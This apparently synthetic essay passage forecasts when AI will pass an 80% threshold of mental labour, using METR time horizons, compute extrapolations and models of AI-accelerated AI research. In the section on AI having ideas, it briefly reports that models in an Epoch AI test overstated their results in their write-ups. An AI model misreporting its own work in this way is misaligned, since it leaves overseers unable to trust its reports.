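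AI companies are working on the problem more directly. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, when used in its coding tool, can keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work for details missing from those notes. This is more like having a very good set of files than a colleague's experience, but good files would help a lot in many offices. Models are also getting better at identifying missing information. On a Scale Labs test of whether agents do this and ask the right questions, the best model scores about 80% and GPT-6 Astra about 65%.

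The objection is also strongest for jobs where people become much more valuable after several years with the same employer. Firms already give a lot of other mental labour to freelancers, temporary staff and outside consultants, who start with little knowledge of the firm. If such a person can do the work from a written brief, the lack of on-the-job learning can't be what keeps AI from doing it.

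### Where AI stands against the 80% threshold

AI can probably outperform people at about half of mental labour, measured by hours worked. This rough estimate draws on McKinsey's figures for American working time, in which reasoning and processing information take up a little over 40% of all hours and non-physical work as a whole takes up 65%. Reasoning and processing information therefore make up about 62% of mental labour, and the rest is work that depends more on social skills, such as managing and negotiating.

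For the 62 hours, a success rate between 50% and 80% seems reasonable. Software and ordinary documents belong near the top of that range or above it, while design and other work with specialised programs would pull the average down. For the 38 hours there is so little evidence that the range has to be very wide, say 10% to 50%. The totals are then

low: 0.50 × 62 + 0.10 × 38 ≈ 35 hours
high: 0.80 × 62 + 0.50 × 38 ≈ 69 hours.

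The success rates are judgements rather than measurements, and someone who gave more weight to the freelance projects would choose lower rates. The top of the range is close to the 68% that McKinsey's figures imply for late 2025, although McKinsey used a lower standard than outperforming people.

Even the high estimate is below 80%, and better performance on documents and code alone can't raise it to that level. If AI outperformed people in all 62 hours of reasoning and information work, it would still need to outperform them in 18 of the other 38 hours, or nearly half. Reaching the threshold for mental labour therefore depends on managing, persuading, teaching and advising, which the tests mostly leave out.

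AI is much further from the threshold if we count whole occupations, because it can probably take over fewer than 5% of them. If each occupation consisted of 20 independent tasks and AI had an 85% chance of success at each, it could take over only 4% of occupations. That figure would normally be much higher because the tasks AI fails at would be concentrated in certain occupations. But almost every office job involves talking to clients, settling disagreements and deciding what to do next, so most occupations contain at least one task that AI can't yet be trusted with. Transcription and routine translation are among the most likely exceptions.

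Better evidence could change both estimates considerably. Published comparisons with human professionals don't cover the latest models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* covers newer models and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, but it scores them relative to another AI model, so it doesn't show how often they beat a person. The biggest gap in the evidence is on work that lasts for months. A good test would give AI systems and newly hired people the same office jobs, colleagues and access to files, and have managers compare their work after six months.

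## When would present trends carry AI past the threshold in mental labour?

AI can probably outperform people at about half of mental labour now, so when it reaches the 80% threshold depends on how fast that share grows. Forecasters have extended three trends: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the share of its answers that experienced workers accept, and the computing power companies use to train it. Simple extrapolations of all three give dates between 2028 and the mid-2030s, though for slightly different events. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with the same kind of data at the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 for a date around 2045.

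### How METR measures a time horizon

The most cited trend is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

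An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ T)),

where T is the human time, a reflects the agent's ability and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With b = 0.6, for example, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so an agent that does ten-hour tasks half the time does two-hour tasks four times in five.

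A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, but results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend comes from plotting each model's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled roughly every four months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024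 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The error bars on the newest values are very wide. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved so many of the hardest tasks that there was little left to show where it would fail. When METR added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, it also warned that its task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The human times are also uncertain for the longest tasks, since METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest.

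These errors affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a consistent error in how METR timed people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift a forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months.

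A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The timing suggests that the trend understates the progress of recent models. AI crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, on the harder stretch, it doubled about every three and a half months, or about every five using the bottom of METR's range.

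### How long until month-long tasks?

A working month is about 167 hours, and the Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 5.8.

That takes 23 months at four months per doubling and 40 months at seven. Naam gives the preview's horizon as 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would bring both dates forward by one to three months.

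More recent starting points come from less direct evidence. Some forecasters estimate time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam estimates that AI completes 16-minute tasks 80% of the time in OpenAI's own research work. He puts the horizons estimated from the index at 33 times that length, or almost nine hours. The table extends all three figures.

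| Starting point | 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Month-long tasks if it doubles every 4 months | If every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, May 2026 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Estimate from the index, October 2026 | About 8.8 hours | 4.2 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| OpenAI's own research work, October 2026 | 16 minutes | 9.3 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

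The faster rate has some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024, and scores on OpenAI's internal version have risen by 16.4 a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). According to Naam, five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so these rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively.

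Naam thinks extrapolations like these are badly wrong about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at Google at about nine minutes, lower than OpenAI's. A low starting point alone would delay the date by less than three years, but the slow growth he sees in OpenAI's figure would delay it much more.

OpenAI's data support both sides of this argument. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve drawn through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a doubling every 19 months. At that pace, agents would not reach 80% success on month-long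 tasks until about 2041.

Two points per curve are too few to forecast a date, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. People tend to hand over harder work once the easier work goes well, which would hide some of the progress. Still, it is believable that agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and an employer who wants to stop checking their work needs that dependability.

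### Why month-long software tasks are not 80% of mental labour

In one respect, a month-long task is a stricter test than most jobs require. Most of the O*NET tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied take a person between one and ten hours, and very few accountants or teachers ever do a single, indivisible task that takes a month (167 hours). METR's long tasks have to be indivisible, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated. If length were the only issue, AI would pass the 80% threshold well before it could do month-long tasks.

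The main difficulty is that almost all the tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

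If AI's horizon for some kind of office work is a hundred times shorter than for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is 27 months at the faster rate and 47 at the slower one. AI would then reach month-long tasks of that kind between the summers of 2030 and 2033. Even a very large gap adds a delay of only a few years if the horizon grows as fast for that work as it does for software. METR's comparison supports that assumption for work that benchmarks can score, but leaves it untested for mediation and management, which have no such benchmark.

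METR also times people who are new to the task, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster, according to Naam, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon may be replacing less than an hour of that person's day. The tasks are also tidy, in that software scores the results automatically, none involves dealing with other people, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers, and he objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

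The complaint about the sample is weaker, because timing slow people would raise every model's horizon without changing the doubling time. The complaint about tidy tasks is serious, and METR largely agrees with it. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their scores fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

METR's update of November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are probably weaker at such tasks because companies train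 them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for succeeding. This works very well when a computer can check the answer, but much less well when success is vague or takes a year to show.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can score high on a benchmark and still fail at office work, and both results are common at present.

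### Text-based tasks by 2030

A projection by Mertens and colleagues avoids the focus on software, because it uses thousands of tasks from nearly every American occupation. They assume that each new generation of models adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, whatever the length of the task:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α + δR − β × log₁₀ T

Here p is the probability of success, R is the model's release date and T is the time a human takes. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, 1.4 when it is 80% and 4.6 when it is 99%.

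At the minimally sufficient standard, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of about 0.35 a year in log-odds. At that rate, it would reach 80% in early 2027, 90% in 2029, 95% in 2031 and 99% in about 2036. The percentage rises more slowly near the end because each year's gain removes a similar fraction of a shrinking number of failures. The full projection, for tasks of all lengths, is 88% to 97% by 2030. Near-perfect success, at the quality of an average worker, comes by about 2035.

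The minimally sufficient standard is too low for a forecast about outperforming people. Mertens and colleagues also project that by 2030 AI's answer will be better than an average worker's 78% to 91% of the time. On these tasks, AI would therefore cross the 80% line around the end of the decade.

The projection is more solid than most because it rests on people's judgements of realistic work, and because a different mathematical curve gave similar results. But Mertens and colleagues regard it as a fast scenario, since it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. They tested only tasks where a language model could save time, put all the necessary information in the prompt, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. This excludes work such as a manager's afternoon of interruptions and unfinished conversations. Their result covers a large part of the reasoning and information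 work that makes up about 62% of mental labour, but little of the rest.

It also shows how much a time horizon depends on the shape of the curve. Success rates in this data hardly fall as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in quality greatly lengthens the horizon. The task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data, yet the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the study. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates. That seems right for most office work, where the main concern is whether an ordinary two-hour task is done correctly.

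### Forecasts from computing power

Other forecasters start with the inputs to AI. They estimate how much computation it takes to train a system that can do human work, and when companies will be able to afford that much. Researchers combine growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms into a single measure called "effective compute". A new algorithm that needs a third of the computation for the same result has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

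Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate the yearly growth as

1.5 (better chips) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11,

which they round down to 10. Each factor is uncertain. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at six times a year.

The amount of computation needed is far less certain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated it by comparison with biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, while all the brains in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. Cotra spread her probabilities over this range and got a median date of about 2050, which she later moved to 2040. Her colleague Tom Davidson published a model in 2023 in which AI takes over cognitive tasks gradually. His best guess was that AI would need 10³⁶ operations, with the algorithms of the early 2020s,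 to do all of them, and a ten-thousandth of that to do 20%. Epoch AI's GATE, from 2025, also simulates the economy. In the model, automation raises output, and investors decide how much of it to spend on more chips and research.

Davidson's numbers give a rough date for the 80% threshold. If AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² operations and all of them at 10³⁶, with the tasks in between spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it can do 80% at 10³⁵. Suppose the largest training run of 2026 uses 10²⁷ operations, and algorithms have become a hundred times more efficient since his baseline. Effective compute is then 10²⁹ operations. If it grows tenfold a year, it will reach 10³⁵ in late 2032. If spending stopped growing today, better chips and algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, and it would reach 10³⁵ in early 2036.

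The gap of about three years between those dates is small compared with the uncertainty in the 10³⁶ guess. Changing that guess by a factor of a thousand, which is well within the range Cotra considered, moves the date by three years if current growth continues, or nearly five if spending stops growing. Nobody has found a good way to narrow that range. Companies have already trained models with far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, and those models still can't do all of an adult's work, so the lowest comparison was too optimistic for current methods. Sarma and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, but they warn that the field lacks independent checks of such models.

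### Power, chips, data and money

Growth of ten times a year can't continue for long. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that companies could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, some 10,000 times more than GPT-4 used. Electricity was the tightest limit. A single site might get one to five gigawatts, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one. The next limit was the supply of advanced chips, because the factories that package them and make their memory take years to expand.

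Text is also running short, since the largest models already train on a sizeable part of what people have written publicly. Genewein and colleagues think companies may get past this fairly smoothly by letting models generate their own data through practice in simulations and in the real world. That has worked well in mathematics and programming. It is unclear whether it works for subjects in which a computer can't check the answers, just as it is unclear whether METR's trend holds for them.

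Money sets a harder limit. If companies spend $500 billion a year on AI infrastructure and multiply that by 2.5 every year, they will be spending $120 trillion a year after six years, about the size of the world economy. Spending growth must therefore slow by the early 2030s at the latest, unless AI has made the economy grow much faster by then. A forecast based on the trend of the 2020s depends on AI passing the threshold before that slowdown or soon after it.

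The cost of using AI is falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. Even if prices fell only fourfold a year, computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So if AI can at first do a kind of mental work only at a very high price, it will probably become cheap enough to compete with human workers within a few years.

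The newest abilities are not cheap, though. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers had agents working for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days each day. That comes to a little over $50 an hour, as much as many skilled people earn, though an agent gets more done in an hour. When AI gets cheaper, people tend to spend the savings on using more of it and on harder problems.

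### The case for 2045

In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu argued for a later date, about 2045, for AI that can do all remote work. They knew these trends well, and they had just left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they had no obvious reason to play AI down.

They argued that people judge AI by the wrong abilities, a version of Moravec's paradox within mental labour. Reasoning seems especially intelligent because people find it hard, but evolution has had very little time to make us good at it, so a machine may not need to be very good to overtake us. Agency and common sense seem easy because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to develop them. An office worker uses both all day, such as when noticing that a request makes no sense, dropping a plan that isn't working, or remembering months later what a client said.

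They also compared the growth in computing power with the abilities AI had gained from it. Since 2012, the computation used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. AI had gained perhaps three broad abilities (playing games, using language and reasoning), or about one for every three orders of magnitude. A remote worker needs several that AI still lacked, such as staying coherent for weeks and using a computer as people do. Only three or four more orders of magnitude seemed possible before power and money ran short around 2030, after which they expected progress to slow a great deal.

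One reply is that staying coherent for longer took less additional compute than this. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 ten months later. At their usual growth rate of fourfold a year, the largest training runs would have grown only about threefold in that time, or half an order of magnitude. Counting abilities is also rather arbitrary. Someone who counted translation, image recognition and programming separately would find that the same growth in compute had produced many more abilities.

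Erdil and Besiroglu could answer that METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, so an agent can complete them without much agency or common sense. The failures of judgement in METR's latest tests fit this account. OpenAI's researchers also still believe they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

A more basic reply is that their date is for all remote work. If a lack of agency and common sense holds AI back, it does so most in a minority of tasks, and AI could do 80% of mental labour years before the rest. Their forecast is therefore closer to the others than it looks. It has also moved, and by November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

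### How the dates compare

| Basis of the forecast | What the date refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | Month-long software tasks, 80% success | 2028–2029 |
| METR's trend, with a horizon 100 times shorter | Month-long tasks in a harder field, 80% success | 2030–2033 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Better than an average worker on about 80% of text-based tasks | About 2030 |
| Computing power, with Davidson's best guess | 80% of cognitive tasks | 2032–2036, give or take many years |
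| Erdil and Besiroglu in 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 |

The agreement among the dates up to 2036 is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume in some form that AI will keep improving as it has since about 2020. A long slowdown would make all of them too early. They are also based mostly on work that someone can write down and check.

If progress on checkable work carries over to managing, advising and teaching within a few years, present trends take AI past the 80% threshold in mental labour in the early or middle 2030s. If it carries over poorly, AI could do nearly all checkable work by 2032 and still be short of the threshold in 2040, because reaching it also requires AI to do almost half of the social tasks. The first possibility seems more likely, since METR found similar growth in different fields, but the nearly flat 80% horizon in OpenAI's own work is a reason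 for doubt. If that horizon is still below an hour at the end of 2027, the dates around 2030 will look much too early.

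## Could AI that does AI research bring the dates forward?

The trend-based dates for mental labour assume that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace. But AI research is mental labour too, and researchers do most of it on computers. If AI does more of that research, it could improve faster than that and pass the 80% threshold earlier. In the extreme case, known as an intelligence explosion, each improvement would take less time than the one before.

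### When the gains compound

A company uses its best AI to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. The company gets more research done, so it trains a better AI sooner, and the better AI speeds up research again. Meanwhile, researchers use up the easy improvements, so each new one takes more research than the last.

Suppose each round of improvement multiplies research output by g and makes the next round d times as difficult. If the first round takes T months, then

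time for round n = T × (d ÷ g)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each round is shorter than the last if g is larger than d, and longer if g is smaller. With a first round of 12 months, g = 1.5 and d = 1.2, the first five rounds take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months, or about 40 months in total, compared with 60 at a constant pace. Taken literally, the formula fits infinitely many rounds into 60 months. Genewein and colleagues point out that such growth in finite systems normally meets frictions and flattens into an S-shaped curve long before then, but nobody knows where those frictions would begin for AI research.

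Now swap the two numbers, so that g = 1.2 and d = 1.5. The rounds take 12, 15, 19, 23 and 29 months, or 98 in all, and progress fades. AI is still a great help in this case, because without it the same five rounds would take 158 months. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not yet evidence that the gains compound. (Real companies also keep adding staff and chips, which is one reason why progress has not faded in the past.)

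Experiments could keep g low. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which ties up expensive chips for hours or weeks. If w is the share of research time that goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [w + (1 − w) ÷ s].

With w = 0.4, making the other work ten times faster speeds up research 2.2 times. Making it a hundred times faster speeds up research only 2.5 times. A company could run more experiments at once, but it would need more chips, which are scarce.

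The way round this limit is to choose better experiments. If an AI picks experiments that yield twice as much information, research goes twice as fast on the same chips. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this skill research taste and treats it as the main driver of any fast intelligence explosion, since better coding matters less and less once chips are the constraint. As before, such an explosion requires taste to improve faster than good ideas become harder to find.

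### Is it happening already?

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

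The estimate is more uncertain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI was already improving fastest.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help competitors go faster too. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's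 research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, found the results alarming. She still thought the debate needed far more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A speed-up could have causes other than AI doing AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, Todd doubted that a feedback loop had begun and thought it more plausible that Anthropic's newest model was simply much larger. METR's later finding about training compute weakens that explanation, though a new way of training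 models could still produce a jump that owes little to AI doing research.

Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are far higher than the measured gains. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. Waiting for experiments could explain some of that gap, and exaggeration probably explains some of the rest. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey of AI use reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high.

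Controlled trials give even lower figures. When METR (2026) timed experienced programmers in early 2025, those who used AI took 19% longer. In a later trial, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range included no effect. That trial probably understates the benefit, because the programmers whom AI helped most were less willing to work without it.

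Anthropic's code output suggests a larger effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this means each researcher's effective output has at least doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, and others at METR disagree with him.

Google DeepMind checked whether AI was speeding up its own work and found no significant speed-up. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

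Google's leaders soon gave a different account. *2027*, a newsletter article by therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on October 14 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that helps to build its successors. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called it a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October finding and the executives' account could both be true if the effect was small until the autumn and then grew, or if better research had not yet shown up in the index. But the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on measurements and executives have products and shares to promote.

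OpenAI's data also suggest faster progress but don't show why. The company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, here OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict that the fall will slow, so a larger budget alone is an unlikely explanation. Better methods could explain it, but people rather than AI may have invented them.

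### Can AI have the ideas?

In tests by researchers outside the AI companies, AI working by itself has usually been much better at engineering than at science. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

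In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and most human researchers would also fail to match a recent human breakthrough. The companies also have stronger models in-house. On narrower tasks AI may already have good research taste. AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research judgements that the testers could verify. Still, the tests fit McCandlish's summary of METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI that does the engineering brings the dates forward somewhat, but an intelligence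 explosion would probably require AI to supply ideas as well.

### The AI Futures Model

The best-known attempt to turn this argument into dates is the AI Futures Model, by the nonprofit that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The model simulates many possible futures, each with different guesses, only some of them based on data, for quantities such as the growth of computing power and the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

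The simulations pass through several milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher can also decide what to research, making human researchers unnecessary. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence exceeds the best people by twice the gap between those people and the median professional.

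To date the automated coder, the authors originally extended METR's time horizons to an assumed length at which AI could replace a whole coding staff. In August 2026 they added two other anchors: AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the organisation's director, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The number of doublings is then

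log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 4.2,

which takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028. Kokotajlo thought the current uplift could be as low as 1.04. Starting from there, the same calculation needs 8.9 doublings and gives the spring of 2030. Uncertainty about how much AI helps today is therefore worth about two years.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is only modest evidence, because he and his colleagues chose most of the inputs by judgement and acknowledge that they may have favoured values that fit their existing views.

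AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for top-expert-dominating AI was 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, both had moved their medians back considerably. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier.

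| Forecast | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo: top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland: automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland: top-expert-dominating AI | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

The April change came partly from new data on time horizons. Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6 also led him to lower the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one. By August his median for top-expert-dominating AI was November 2028, according to a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's update.

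The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. METR's estimate was 1.9 times the historical rate, and attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives roughly the same figure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

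They supported the new dates with several methods, which gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Many of these methods rely on the same few figures about Anthropic, so they would all be wrong if METR's estimate were too high. They also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

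Top-expert-dominating AI is the milestone that matters for the 80% threshold, because a machine that reached it would already have passed the threshold for mental labour. A superhuman AI researcher might not have, since it could be better than anyone at designing training runs and still be a poor manager or negotiator. The model simulates coding and research taste in detail, but its authors describe its treatment of the step from those skills to general ability as very rough. Its dates for ordinary office work are therefore considerably less reliable than its dates for AI research.

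### Patel and Erdil

On November 13, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

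The comparison with mathematics holds in some respects. Many people thought new proofs needed a kind of insight that language models lacked, and AI researchers say similar things about their own work. Pretraining research also has a clear measure of success, since a method either lowers the loss or doesn't. But a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while a training method may have to be tested at enormous scale before anyone knows how well it works. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence of whether AI can have good ideas than of how quickly a company can test them.

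Ege Erdil remains more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. "Full automation" can mean either all remote work or all work, including physical labour. If he meant remote work, his date is five years earlier than the 2045 that he and Besiroglu gave for it in 2025. His forecast has moved further if he meant all work, because the new date would also cover robots. Either way, his date for 80% of mental labour should be earlier than 2040.

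Patel and Erdil disagree sharply about 2030 and much less about 2050. Erdil thinks full automation is more likely than not well before 2050, even without an intelligence explosion. They differ largely over g and d, that is, over whether better AI researchers would outrun the growing difficulty and the shortage of chips, or use up the easy gains and slow down. The AI Futures Model also takes the slow case seriously. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast episode recorded before the 2026 revisions, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, but a one-in-five chance of ten years or more.

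A steady speed-up would bring the dates forward even if it never compounded. If the ordinary trend needs another five to nine years to reach 80% of mental labour, progress at 1.7 times the normal rate would take about three to five, reaching the threshold between late 2029 and early 2032. The real gain is probably smaller, because trends fitted to 2024–2026 already include some of the acceleration, and because much of the remaining work is managing, advising and persuading, where AI can't quickly find out whether it did well.

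### Would robots come sooner too?

Better AI could speed up some robotics research in the same way, including writing control software, designing hands and joints, and training robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements. Engineers can do part of this work in simulation, where a thousand virtual robots can practise overnight. Other parts require physical tests that can't be rushed, such as checking whether a gripper still works after a year of washing dishes or whether a machine can lift frail patients safely. Factories and supplies of materials also take time to build up, but they affect cost and adoption more than capability, which a few robots in a laboratory could demonstrate.

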